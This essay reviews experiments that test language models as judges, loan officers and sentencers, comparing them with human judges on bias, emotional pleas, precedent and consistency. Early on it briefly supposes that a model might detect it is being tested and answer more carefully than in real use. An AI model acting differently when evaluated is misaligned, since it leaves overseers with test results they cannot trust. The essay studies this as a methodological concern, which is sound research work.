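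An edit can also make the file contradict itself. For example, a tester might add "Defendant is female" to a judgment that elsewhere calls the defendant a father of two. Hu and colleagues instructed their models to give priority to the added sentence in such cases. That resolves the contradiction, but it also makes the detail more prominent than it would normally be.

A model may detect that someone is testing it. Hu and colleagues added the presiding judge's savings and the defendant's sexual orientation as short, separate sentences, though court files rarely mention either. Training data probably includes many discussions of bias tests, so a sentence like that could prompt a more careful answer than the model would give in real use. It could also exaggerate a bias by making the attribute conspicuous. Testers can reduce both risks by conveying the attribute through a name or a pronoun, as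 a court clerk would.

### Hardship stories under a clear rule

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can disregard an emotional appeal. In one scenario, a homeowner applies to refinance a mortgage. The lender requires a credit score of at least 680 and the applicant has 672, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version of the file adds a vivid plea about housing insecurity and personal danger. Another adds a neutral passage of about the same length on an unrelated subject, such as a botanical garden, to test whether a longer prompt changes the answer regardless of its content. A third raises the score to 700, which makes approval correct, to test whether the model refuses everyone.

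Chun and Elkins wrote nine such scenarios, three each on loans, student grade appeals and emergency-room triage. The pleas had three levels of emotional intensity and were written in either fluent or fragmentary prose. The researchers ran every version 20 times on eight models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3-8B, and collected 16,564 usable answers.

The approval rate was 0.1 percentage points lower with a plea than with a neutral passage (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 1.4 points higher). More intense pleas had no more effect than mild ones. Only Mistral-7B showed a statistically significant change, approving 2.6 points less often with a plea. However, it also more often failed to return a usable answer for the neutral versions, which could account for the difference.

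Chun and Elkins express the result as Cohen's $h$, a measure of the distance between two proportions $p_1$ and $p_2$:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}.$$

The formula gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% has an $h$ of 0.2, and so does a rise from 1% to 4%. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The effect on the models' decisions was 0.003. For comparison, Chun and Elkins cite a 2006 meta-analysis by Steblay and colleagues. It covered 48 studies in which jurors heard inadmissible evidence and a judge told them to disregard it. Chun and Elkins convert its results to an $h$ of roughly 0.30 to 0.45. The models approved about 35% of applications, so an effect of that size would have raised approvals to between 50% and 58%.

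This comparison probably overstates the models' advantage. A confession that the police obtained illegally may still be true, so a juror who cannot forget it is responding to real information about guilt. Chun and Elkins deliberately wrote pleas that contained no information about the credit score or any other criterion. Jurors also have to decide whether a doubt is reasonable, which is much harder than checking whether 672 is at least 680. Loan officers might do very well on the same nine scenarios. Chun and Elkins did not test any, and they call a direct human study the most important next step. (Other researchers have given models the sympathetic and unsympathetic parties from experiments on human judges, which allows a closer comparison.)

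The versions with changed evidence are some evidence that the models were not simply rigid. The models changed their decision when they should have in 82% of these checks overall, and in 97% to 100% of the loan and triage checks. But in two of the grade-appeal scenarios, they did so only 44% and 55% of the time. In those two scenarios, we can conclude little from the lack of any response to a plea, because the models often failed to respond to relevant evidence as well.

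### Were the models just following instructions?

One objection is that the prompt had effectively told the models to ignore the plea. It labelled the plea inadmissible, the lender's rules made hardship narratives inadmissible, and the instructions were to consider only admissible facts. Ignoring the plea under those instructions doesn't show how a model would treat one without them.

Chun and Elkins reply that jurors receive such orders too and often fail to follow them. They also reran the experiment with fewer cues. When they labelled the plea "applicant statement" and gave no instruction about it, approvals were 1.0 point higher than with a neutral passage. In another experiment, they deleted the rules against hardship narratives and moved the plea into the list of case facts, and approvals were 2.4 points higher.

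Neither result is statistically significant, but the evidence that any effect is negligible is weaker than in the main experiment. The confidence interval for the 2.4-point rise runs from −1.1 to +5.8 points, so the true effect could be almost double the three points that Chun and Elkins treat as negligible. Their account of the "applicant statement" test is also inconsistent. The main text reports results from all eight models, but an appendix describes a test on only three open-weight models, because some commercial providers restrict changes to the system prompt. If the appendix is right, this part of the reply does not cover GPT-5 Mini or Claude.

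Their third argument is that the models do not follow instructions rigidly, but the evidence for it seems to support the objection. When the researchers added one line telling the models to approve regardless, approvals rose from 34% to 85%, and only Claude Haiku 4.5 did not comply. A model that abandons the rules when given a one-line instruction to approve would presumably also disregard a plea if instructed to ignore it.

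The objection therefore narrows the finding, but the finding is still useful. A court that wants its model to disregard a type of appeal can tell it to, and these models would very probably comply. Every version of the prompt contained a rule that fixed the right answer, even when the researchers removed some of the warnings. So the experiment is much weaker evidence about how models apply a standard like "reasonable excuse", where people disagree about whether hardship should count.

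Chun and Elkins's extension of this work to immigration law has the same limit. They tested five rules, including a filing deadline for asylum claims and a minimum period of physical presence for citizenship. Pleas raised approvals by 0.8 points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.1), a small but detectable effect. Accounts of torture had no effect on the asylum-deadline decisions. Llama-3-8B showed the largest rise, 6.1 points across the five rules. The researchers had screened out rules with broad waivers, because a moving story might legitimately support an exception under those rules. This made the test cleaner but excluded the cases in which an official has the most discretion.

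### Different sentences for the same crime

Judges have much more discretion over the length of a prison term than over the verdict. An early study by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), *Evaluation Ethics of LLMs in Legal Domain*, suggested that bias could appear in sentencing even when verdicts looked fair. The researchers changed the defendant's gender, age and occupation in 11 Chinese criminal cases. GPT-4, now long superseded, convicted every defendant but gave the men an average of 99.6 months in prison and the women 53.4. Eleven cases are far too few to measure the gap reliably, and the verdicts could not reveal bias because the model convicted everyone.

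Hu and colleagues worked on a much larger scale. They tested 65 attributes, from the defendant's sex to whether the court broadcast the trial online, and asked 16 models for a sentence in months. To isolate the effect of an attribute, they fitted this equation to the answers:

$$\ln(\text{sentence}+1) = \beta_{\text{case}} + \alpha + \varepsilon.$$

The term $\beta_{\text{case}}$ absorbs everything the versions of a case share, $\alpha$ is the effect of the changed attribute, and $\varepsilon$ is leftover noise. An $\alpha$ of 0.05 means the sentence is about 5% longer, which is three months on a five-year term.

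The table shows how four changes affected five of the models at temperature zero, with the published coefficients converted into percentages. A dash means that Hu and colleagues list no effect significant at the 10% level.

| Change to the file | GLM 4 | GLM 4 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemini Flash 1.5 | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant is female, not male | −3% | +6% | +11% | +11% | −3% |
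| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | +2% | −9% | −10% | −12% | – |
| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | −5% | −11% | – | −5% | −6% |
| Judge has no savings, not a million yuan | +7% | +6% | +6% | +12% | +9% |

Hu and colleagues write that where gender mattered, the models generally treated women more leniently, as human decision-makers do in some studies. But their tables show mixed results. GLM 4, Phi 4 and Qwen2.5 72B gave women shorter sentences, while the other three models in the table and a smaller version of Gemini Flash gave them longer ones. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model has inherited a familiar human prejudice, or that two models from the same developer are biased in the same direction. GLM 4 and GLM 4 Flash, for example, have opposite biases for both women and ethnic minorities.

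The defendant's savings are arguably a contested cue, since some lawyers would say that poverty makes a theft less blameworthy. No similar argument seems to apply to the judge's savings. Yet all five models in the table gave longer sentences when told that the judge had no savings, while two models outside the table, Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, gave sentences 5% to 6% shorter.

With so many attributes, some effects will look significant by chance. Hu and colleagues made 96 comparisons per model, so a 10% significance threshold should produce about ten false positives. At temperature zero, they found between 12 and 39 significant effects per model, and in 14 of 15 models there were too many to plausibly be due to chance. Most models showed fewer significant effects at temperature 1. The researchers suggest that the added randomness hides the bias. This is likely, because noisier answers make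 an average difference harder to detect even if it hasn't shrunk.

They also report how often changing one attribute changed the sentence at all. At temperature zero, the rate was 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash and 59% for LFM 40B, the least consistent model, with a median of 17%. These rates count even a one-month change, so they are not flip rates in the usual sense, and they include ordinary variation between repeat runs. The average effects in the table are better evidence of bias, since random variation should not consistently favour one group.

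None of these models was fit to sentence anyone. Their sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, or 219% of the real term. An underestimate cannot be off by more than 100%, so many of the sentences must have been far too long. Most of the models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering, and the newest dated from January 2025. Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger models in their sample were less biased, but current models could still behave differently.

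### Why both results can hold

Part of the explanation is that a yes-or-no answer can hide a small influence. Suppose a model's overall leaning in a case is a number $s$, and it approves the application when $s$ is above zero. A plea that adds an amount $b$ to the leaning changes the decision only if

$$-b < s \le 0.$$

If the applicant plainly fails the lender's rule, $s$ is far below zero and the plea does not change the result. A sentence measured in months has no such threshold, so an equally small influence can lengthen or shorten every term. The near-zero effect of pleas is therefore consistent with a model that gives them no weight or one that gives them too little weight to overcome a clear rule.

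On this account, pleas should matter more in close cases, which include hard legal questions. Chun and Elkins tried three borderline scenarios. In one, a student had completed 40% of an assignment and the rule required "substantial progress", a standard much like "reasonable excuse". A plea raised the approval rate by an average of 8.2 percentage points across the eight models. The rate rose by 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 37 for Grok 4.1 Fast, so the other six must on average have become slightly less likely to approve. The confidence interval for the eight-model average is −1.5 to +17.9 points, and Chun and Elkins warn that this was the largest effect among many comparisons. A plea had almost no effect in a triage case with borderline vital signs, which also called for judgment. In the third scenario, the applicant barely met every lending threshold, and the models always approved, with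 or without a plea. The evidence that pleas matter more in close cases is therefore suggestive at best, though it comes from the scenario that most resembles a hard legal question.

An average near zero can also hide changes in individual cases. In the main experiment, replacing a neutral passage with a plea flipped the decision in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs, or 2.9%. Of these flips, 88 favoured the applicant and 106 did not, so they nearly cancelled out. Chun and Elkins attribute them to leftover randomness. But when they ran six models at temperature zero, which should remove most of the randomness, the flip rate was 6.3%. Some of the models were different, which may explain the rise. Or the pleas may have pushed different decisions in opposite directions, as argument order probably did with GPT-5-nano. Comparing the 20 runs of each prompt with one another would show how often the decision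 changes when the prompt stays the same, which is needed to tell whether the pleas caused any of the flips.

A follow-up used more manipulative pleas written by another model. Average approvals rose by only 0.6 points, yet the reported flip rate was 43%. If that rate were correct, the pleas would have reversed many decisions in both directions. A mistake in matching the pairs seems more likely. Approval was correct in three of the nine scenarios, so comparing answers from randomly chosen scenarios would produce "flips" about 44% of the time.

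Averages in the sentencing data need the same caution, because a court that looked only at the average could miss how badly a model had treated some women. If a model gives women sentences that are 6% longer on average but changes only one sentence in ten, those changed sentences are about 60% longer on average.

Besides the type of decision, the two studies differ in the details they changed and the models they tested. Chun and Elkins tested emotional pleas, while Hu and colleagues tested identity and court procedure, and a model could easily be affected by one and not the other. Chun and Elkins cite work by Germani and Spitale, who found that models rated the same text differently when told that its author came from China. The two studies have no model version in common. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to make both kinds of edit to the same files, give the edited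 files to the same current models, and ask for both a verdict and a sentence.

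## Experiments first run on human judges

Chun and Elkins compared their models with jurors who had heard different cases under different instructions. A closer comparison is possible when human judges have already decided the same case. The tester gives the model the file the judges received, varies the same details, and checks whether the model's decisions change as the judges' did.

Few case files have been tested on judges, because judges are hard to recruit. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, argue that students and members of the public are poor substitutes, since lay people mostly behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks. They add that an experiment has to vary the law itself. One that varies only the parties' personal details leaves much of the judges' behaviour unexplained and can't show whether the law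 accounts for the rest. Two experiments on US federal judges varied both the law and the parties' details, and Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School have since repeated them with language models.

### A war-crimes appeal in four versions

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, asked 32 federal judges attending a programme at Harvard to decide an appeal at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court for war crimes committed there. The judges had about 50 minutes and read the file on tablets that logged which documents they opened.

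The experiment's *Online Appendix* (2026) reproduces the file, which closely follows a real case. The defendant was the most senior officer in his country's army, which supplied ammunition, fuel, training and officers' salaries to an armed group in Bosnia. He knew the group was killing civilians. The trial court convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. The parties agreed on the facts, and the prosecution accepted that he must be acquitted if aiding and abetting requires "specific direction", meaning help aimed at the crimes themselves and not just at the war effort. The judges therefore only had to decide whether the law requires specific direction.

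Spamann and Klöhn varied two features of the file: the defendant and a recent precedent from the tribunal's appeal chamber. In half of the versions the defendant was Borislav Vuković, a Serbian general who later chaired the United Serbia Party and advised his government on "the rehabilitation of Serb victims of Albanian persecution". In the other half he was Ante Horvat, a Croatian general who later helped lead a reconciliation commission and whose brief expressed deep regret for the bloodshed. The precedent was either *Šainović*, which supported the conviction because the chamber said that specific direction was not required, or *Vasiljević*, which supported an acquittal because the chamber described an aider's acts as "specifically directed" to a crime.

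A factorial experiment varies two or more features independently. This one had four versions, and each judge decided one of them.

| Defendant | Precedent | Result if the precedent decides | Result if sympathy decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vuković | *Šainović* | Affirm | Affirm |
| Vuković | *Vasiljević* | Reverse | Affirm |
| Horvat | *Šainović* | Affirm | Reverse |
| Horvat | *Vasiljević* | Reverse | Reverse |

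Let $A_{VS}$ be the share of judges who affirm when the defendant is Vuković and the precedent is *Šainović*, and label the other three versions in the same way, with $H$ for Horvat and $W$ for *Vasiljević*. The effect of the defendant is the average gap between the two men with the precedent held fixed:

$$E_{\text{defendant}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{VS} - A_{HS}) + (A_{VW} - A_{HW})\right].$$

The effect of the precedent is the average gap between the two precedents with the defendant held fixed:

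$$E_{\text{precedent}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{VS} - A_{VW}) + (A_{HS} - A_{HW})\right].$$

A judge who always followed the precedent would show a defendant effect of zero and a precedent effect of 100 points, while one who always decided by sympathy would show the reverse.

### What judges, students and GPT-4o did

The federal judges were 45 percentage points more likely to rule against the unsympathetic defendant, Vuković, than against the other defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect. A group of law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. In their written reasons, the judges concentrated on the precedent and other legal and policy arguments, and did not mention the defendants' characteristics.

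*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2023) compared 91 students at elite US law schools with 31 of the judges. Unlike the judges' decisions, the students' decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant. The two groups also opened different documents and wrote different kinds of reasons.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the appeal to GPT-4o. Its decisions, like the students', depended strongly on the precedent and not on the defendant. They call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning it decides by the rule or precedent even when fairness or sympathy would favor a different outcome.

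The contrast with the judges is real, but the estimate for the judges is imprecise. If the 32 judges were split evenly between the two defendants, the margin of error on the 45-point gap is between 25 and 30 points. The effect is very unlikely to be zero, but it could be 20 points or 70. The experiment found no effect of precedent on the judges, but with only 16 judges per precedent, it could easily have missed a true effect of 20 or even 30 points. It shows that the judges followed the precedent much less than the students did, but not that they ignored it.

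The precedents did not compel an answer either. The defence could reply to *Šainović* that, according to a dissenting judge, the chamber had not needed to settle the point, and that the accused in that case had helped his own army and been present at the scene. The prosecution could reply to *Vasiljević* that the defence had taken one sentence out of context, from a passage that was not meant to define aiding and abetting. A judge who found either reply convincing could properly decide against the precedent. Spamann and Klöhn themselves call the precedent weak. In the introduction to their first draft, Posner and Saran write that GPT-4o followed the law more accurately than the judges did. But its strong response to a weak precedent could also mean that it gave the precedent too much weight.

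Besides the defendant's remorse and later career, the "sympathy" edit changed his nationality, the towns where the crimes happened, and how he learned of them. Horvat heard about the crimes from NATO while helping to enforce a no-fly zone against Serbian violations, whereas Vuković's staff read about them in diplomatic reports. The American judges may have been reacting to a Serbian general or to an officer who worked with NATO, rather than to remorse. None of these details bears on whether the law requires specific direction, so the cue was irrelevant whichever one the judges reacted to. But to learn which detail moved them, a tester would have to change the details one at a time.

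Anyone who reuses the file should also correct an error in the *Šainović* version, where the prosecution's brief says that the decision "required" specific direction instead of "rejected" it. The appendix reports that no judge's written reasons showed signs of confusion, but a model might take the word literally.

### Attempts to make the model decide like a judge

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o less formalist by changing the prompts. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they explicitly told it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, their short account of the paper, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always then dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The paper's January 2025 abstract says the prompts had "little success", and the revised abstract says "no success".

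The failure of the prediction prompt is the more surprising of the two. To forecast what judges will do, a model only has to know that they respond to remorse, even if it doesn't believe remorse is relevant. Posner suggested in a lecture that GPT-4o might not know this because models learn from what he calls the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives behind it. The University of Chicago Law School summarises the lecture in *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. For example, someone who had read only the written reasons of the judges in the experiment would have concluded that they were arguing about the precedent.

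The short account, which Claude drafted from the paper and Posner and Saran lightly edited, goes further and describes formalism as "deeply embedded" in the model's architecture. A handful of unsuccessful prompts on one model and one case cannot support a claim about architecture. Ori Katz and Eyal Zamir later tested models including GPT-4o and found that the same two kinds of prompt did reduce formalism somewhat.

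### Choosing the law after a car accident

In the second experiment, reported in *Law Matters* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a much more ordinary dispute, a lawsuit over a car accident, and again allowed 50 minutes to decide it. The accident and the parties' shared home were connected to Kansas and Nebraska, but the lawsuit was in Wyoming or South Dakota. A court in that position must first decide which state's law governs the claim, a question lawyers call choice of law. The choice mattered because one of the two possible laws appeared to cap the damages.

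Wyoming follows the traditional rule, *lex loci delicti*, under which the law of the place of the accident applies. South Dakota uses a standard from an influential restatement of American law, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. When the accident happens in one state and both parties live in the other, this standard can lead to the law of their home state instead. Klerman and Spamann created eight versions of the case by varying the court, the two locations and which party was more sympathetic.

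Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the judges' decisions, or that the rule constrained them more than the standard. They found no evidence that sympathy affected the decisions. Their summary, published by Lutzi (2023) in *Law Matters*, adds that the judges showed some bias towards plaintiffs, and that those who were supposed to apply the standard tended to apply the older rule. In a 2021 draft, they also noted that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap.

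The claim that sympathy sways human judges therefore rests on the war-crimes appeal. About twice as many judges decided the car-accident case, and they showed no such effect. The only finding common to both experiments is that the law had less influence than lawyers would expect.

Posner and Saran repeated the car-accident experiment in a second paper, *Silicon Formalism*. Computertrends, a Czech trade magazine, reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result in 100% of runs, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. The other models were Gemini 2.5 Pro (92%), o4-mini (79%), Llama 4 Maverick (75%), GPT-4.1 (50%) and Llama 4 Scout (50%). Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more sympathetic party.

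A score of 50% can mean different things in this design. The table below shows how two simple habits would perform, leaving out sympathy and assuming that the standard favours the law of the parties' shared home.

| Court's method | State with the damages cap | Correct result | Always apply the law of the accident | Always award full damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Where the accident happened | Cap | Right | Wrong |
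| Rule | Where the parties live | Full damages | Right | Right |
| Standard | Where the accident happened | Full damages | Wrong | Right |
| Standard | Where the parties live | Cap | Wrong | Wrong |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout may have been guessing, or they may have applied the traditional rule in every run without taking into account that South Dakota had abandoned it. Either habit would be right half the time on average. Only varying the court's legal method would reveal that a model always applied the traditional rule.

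The judges' 52% is equally ambiguous. With 61 judges, the margin of error runs from 40% to 65%. Their known tendencies to use the older rule and to compensate plaintiffs in full would each pull the score towards 50%. Some judges may therefore have had firm, consistent views that the scoring counts as errors half of the time.

The gap between the judges and GPT-5 is too large to be due to chance. On this question, the newest models in the comparison applied a stated legal method more reliably than federal judges who had 50 minutes and no clerks. The differences among the models also matter to a court choosing one. Computertrends reports scores from 50% to 100% for systems released within about a year of one another, so a general finding about "language models" would have been wrong about several of them.

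### Law or justice, but no balance between them

In both of those experiments, the model had to work out what the law required. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) studied cases where the law is fairly clear but applying it seems unjust. Its six experiments used short written scenarios and collected about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and with legal professionals, some of them judges.

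The human participants balanced the legal rule against the fairness of the result, but the models did not. When instructed to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. When instructed to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

Suppose the market regulations in Dana Reyes's case said only that a stallholder who closes for 28 days loses her licence. A human official might enforce that rule against most people but hesitate to enforce it against Reyes, who was nursing her mother. Going by Katz and Zamir's findings, a model told to apply the regulations would very probably revoke her licence, while one told to do justice would probably let her keep it. The person who wrote the instruction would therefore have decided the case before Reyes filed anything, and two agencies with the same regulations and the same model could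 reach opposite results in every such case because one had written "apply the law" in its prompt and the other "reach a fair outcome".

In Katz and Zamir's results, the models seem to follow whichever of the two goals the prompt names without considering both, perhaps because they can't. GPT-4o's formalism in the war-crimes appeal may therefore not have been a fixed preference for rules over fairness, since an instruction to do justice would then have had little effect. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict judges' decisions, made them somewhat less formalist, though they remained far more rigid than the human participants.

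Katz and Zamir also report that asking for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect on the models, although both affected humans. That seems to conflict with *Judge AI*, where precedent had a strong effect on GPT-4o. A likely explanation is that precedent did different work in the two experiments. In the war-crimes appeal it was the best evidence of what the law was, so changing it changed the legal answer. If a scenario already states a clear rule and the model already follows it, a precedent that confirms the rule has nothing left to change. (Experiments that retrieve past cases for a model raise further problems, which come up later.)

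### Less variation than among humans

The models' decisions also varied far less than the humans' did. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* found the same in sentencing. When 123 retired judges and versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude chose sentences in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, the models' sentences differed from one another significantly less than the judges' did.

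These comparisons match a hundred different judges against a hundred runs of GPT-4o, which is a single decision-maker. To measure the same thing in both, a tester could either ask each judge to decide the same file twice, some months apart, or run many different models once each. In *Silicon Formalism*, seven models ranged from right half the time to always right on a single dispute, which suggests that the second approach would make the models look worse than the current comparisons do.

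A defendant may not care about this distinction. Two people with the same case cannot count on getting the same result from human judges. If every court in a country used the same model, they usually would, but they would also be affected by the same mistakes. Katz and Zamir say that consistency is generally a virtue in decision-making but also discuss its shortcomings.

### Whether the models "follow the law"

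The experiments support something narrower than the conclusion that language models follow the law and human judges do not.

It covers very few disputes. Posner and Saran used one war-crimes appeal and one car accident. Running a model thousands of times on one dispute gives a precise estimate for that dispute and says little about the next. To see why, let $\tau$ be the amount by which the true effect of a cue typically varies from case to case, and $\sigma$ the random variation between runs. With $k$ cases and $n$ runs of each, the estimated average effect has a variance of

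$$\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma^2}{kn}.$$

More runs shrink the second term but not the first. If the effect of sympathy typically varies by 20 percentage points between cases, an estimate from one case will typically be about 20 points from the average, however many runs it uses. With six cases, the typical error falls to about 8 points. So Katz and Zamir's 50,000 decisions are better evidence than Posner and Saran's mostly because they come from six experiments.

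In other settings, models do respond to personal details. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* gave models a task from research on mock juries. The models returned guilty verdicts less often than the human participants (21% against 49%) but, like them, were biased against White defendants. They also judged guilt more likely when the accuser had reported the crime sooner, which hardly affected the humans. Hu and colleagues found that the prison terms models gave varied with the defendant's sex and the judge's savings. Jurors decide what happened and sentencing judges decide the length of a sentence, and no rule fixes the answer in either task. GPT-4o may have been unaffected by Vuković's politics only because it had a precedent to follow.

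The models may also have seen the test before. Spamann told the judges in his invitation that he hoped they were "completely unfamiliar" with the applicable law, because he wanted to watch them reason from the file. No large language model meets that condition, because the tribunal's judgments and a good deal of commentary on specific direction are public. GPT-4o may also have encountered the experiment, whose published summary says that the defendants' characteristics are legally irrelevant. The file is on a Harvard website, where future models can learn from it, and drafts of the car-accident paper have been online since 2021.

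Two results suggest that exposure is not the main explanation. If GPT-4o had remembered how the real judges voted, it should have been able to predict that a panel would be harder on Vuković, but it could not. GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, scored only 50% on a study that had been public for about four years. Exposure may still have helped the models that did well. A tester could check by moving the dispute to an invented tribunal with an invented doctrine. If the model is reasoning from the file, the precedent should matter just as much there.

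The most serious difficulty is that the 61 judges split almost evenly on the car accident, as competent people do on hard questions, but GPT-5's 100% score requires an answer key, which hard legal questions lack. Perhaps the question was hard, at least under the standard, in which case "100% correct" means only that GPT-5 always agreed with the researchers' reading of South Dakota law. Or perhaps it had a right answer that many judges missed because the field was unfamiliar and time was short. The second explanation seems more likely for the Wyoming versions, where the judge only had to determine where the accident happened. Posner said in his lecture that the judges occasionally made factual or legal errors. But if competent judges can split on a question with a clear answer, some of the split appeal decisions that researchers collect as hard questions may have clear answers too.

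The war-crimes appeal is closer to a truly hard question, since one of the tribunal's own judges dissented on this issue in *Šainović*. GPT-4o followed the most recent decision in the file, which is reasonable when a higher court or an earlier panel has just answered the question. This result doesn't show what the model would do if the file contained no such decision, or two that conflicted.

Neither experiment tested a standard like "reasonable excuse". Under South Dakota's standard, the court weighs connections between a dispute and two states, and a model can do that without considering anyone's hardship. Under the clause in Reyes's case, at least some of her circumstances are part of the legal test, so a model that dismissed her mother's illness as only a reason for sympathy would be misapplying the law. Katz and Zamir found that models treat law and justice as alternatives, which makes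 this error a real worry. To find out whether models make it, testers would need cases in which the legal rule itself requires fairness.

### Two readings of the human departures

A *Washington Post* column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, says the war-crimes result may show either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom. Which reading is right depends on the particular departure from the law.

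For the war-crimes appeal, error is the better explanation. Rachlinski (2015), in *Heart Versus Head*, notes that judicial oaths require judges to put aside their feelings about the parties. The appeal also raised a general question, whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction, and the answer would apply to every later defendant, remorseful or not. Horvat's regret cannot change the elements of the offence. If the judges had thought it could, they were free to say so in their reasons, but they wrote about precedent and policy.

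Remorse and later good conduct can properly reduce a sentence, but the judges could only find the defendant guilty or not guilty. A judge who thought 27 years was too long for Horvat could shorten it only by acquitting him. If judges acquitted him for that reason, their decisions would be less arbitrary, though it would still be the wrong way to answer the legal question.

Posner and Saran are more sympathetic to the judges. They start from the resemblance between GPT-4o and law students. "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner asked in his lecture. Most people would agree that experienced judges are better at judging than students. If the judges depart from formal rules and the students don't, the departures may be part of what makes the judges better, because experience teaches them when a rule will produce an unjust result.

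This argument is weaker than it seems, because judges can be better than students overall and still have some worse habits, such as relying on first impressions when they have 50 minutes for an unfamiliar case. Students also have recent practice at exams that reward spotting the precedent and ignoring everything else. Experience does seem to make judges less responsive to some irrelevant influences. *'Ideology' or 'Situation Sense'?* tested whether political outlook affected the decisions of 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public. According to Tipping the Scales' *Those Ugly Debt Per Job Numbers*, judges with opposed outlooks reached the same results in cases that divided the public, while law students were nearly as biased as the public. So a model that resembles students in the war-crimes appeal does not necessarily resemble them in other respects, and deciding like a judge sometimes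 means being less easily swayed by irrelevant influences.

Discretion is a more plausible explanation in the car accident case. As Computertrends reports, Posner and Saran stress that a standard leaves judges some freedom, so apparent inconsistency may be a deliberate effort to avoid a result that seems morally or socially wrong. Awarding a badly injured person full compensation despite a cap could be an example. But discretion does not explain the departures under Wyoming's rule, which leaves almost no freedom. It also fits poorly with the judges' tendency to fall back on the older, more mechanical rule when applying the standard, since someone using discretion to soften the law would be unlikely to choose the more rigid method.

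A further experiment could help show whether judges who treat the two men differently are exercising discretion or being swayed without noticing. Each judge would decide Vuković's appeal and then, a few weeks later, Horvat's, with the same precedent in both. The researchers would then show both decisions to any judge who had treated the men differently and ask for a defense of the difference. A judge who was exercising discretion should be able to give a reason and stand by it, while one who had been swayed without noticing would more likely want to change one of the votes.

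## Showing the model past cases and anchors

In the war-crimes experiment, the researchers chose the precedent that each judge saw. A system built for a court or council would more likely search a database itself for the past cases most similar to the new one and add them to the prompt. Developers call this retrieval. For Dana Reyes, the search might return the cases of three earlier stallholders who closed for more than 28 days to care for a relative, each with the council's decision.

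Past cases are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant than argument order or a surname, because their legal weight depends on who decided them and how they got into the prompt.

### When a past decision should count

A higher court's precedent normally binds a lower court, but *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) describes two exceptions. A court with the power to overrule the precedent may have done so, or the judges who set it may have disregarded a precedent that bound them. If neither exception applies to the national appeal court's ruling on nursing a parent, that ruling should move the model's decisions towards Reyes.

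The council's own files don't bind it in this way, and if the search returns an arbitrary few of them, their outcomes are an irrelevant cue. Suppose the council has accepted 60% of such excuses and the search in effect picks three files at random. The search would give the model three acceptances for about 22% of stallholders and three refusals for about 6%, although nothing in those stallholders' own cases explains the difference.

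A long and consistent practice is a contested cue, because people can disagree about whether it should affect the decision. If the council has accepted every excuse like Reyes's for ten years, she can argue that refusing hers would treat like cases differently. The council can reply that it may correct a practice that was too lenient. A tester therefore has to decide what a set of past cases represents before counting a change in the model's decision as a fault.

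### One refund request beside different past cases

A past case adds both its facts and its recorded outcome to the prompt. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the two independently. The models in the study decided refunds, warranty claims and similar requests under written policies, which is closer to a licensing officer's work than to an appeal court's.

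In one example, a customer asks the games shop Steam to refund a game bought 9 days earlier and played for 3 hours, because an update removed the co-operative mode that the shop had advertised. The policy guarantees a refund within 14 days of purchase if the game has been played for under 2 hours, and lets the shop decide other requests. With no past cases in the prompt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in one of six runs.

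The researchers then added three past cases with the same complaint but a much weaker claim. One sought a refund of in-game currency, another came from an account with a ban on that game, and the third came 200 days after purchase and 120 hours of play. When the prompt recorded all three as approved, the model approved the new request in all six runs, citing "similar past cases" in one of them. It never approved the request when the prompt recorded the three as refused or showed no outcomes.

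Yao and colleagues also showed the model three stronger applicants, whose requests were identical except that they had played for between 40 minutes and an hour and a half. With no outcomes shown, the model again approved the new request in none of six runs. It had approved this request in only one run without past cases, so its approval rate could hardly drop, and the effect of stronger applicants is visible only across many requests.

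The main experiment used 65 requests under nine real policies, which the researchers paraphrased. They chose requests that DeepSeek had approved in one, two or three of four trial runs. They ran each request six times in each of seven conditions, for 2,730 decisions. The table gives the share approved.

| Outcome shown on all three past cases | Past cases that deserved approval | Past cases that deserved refusal |
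|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
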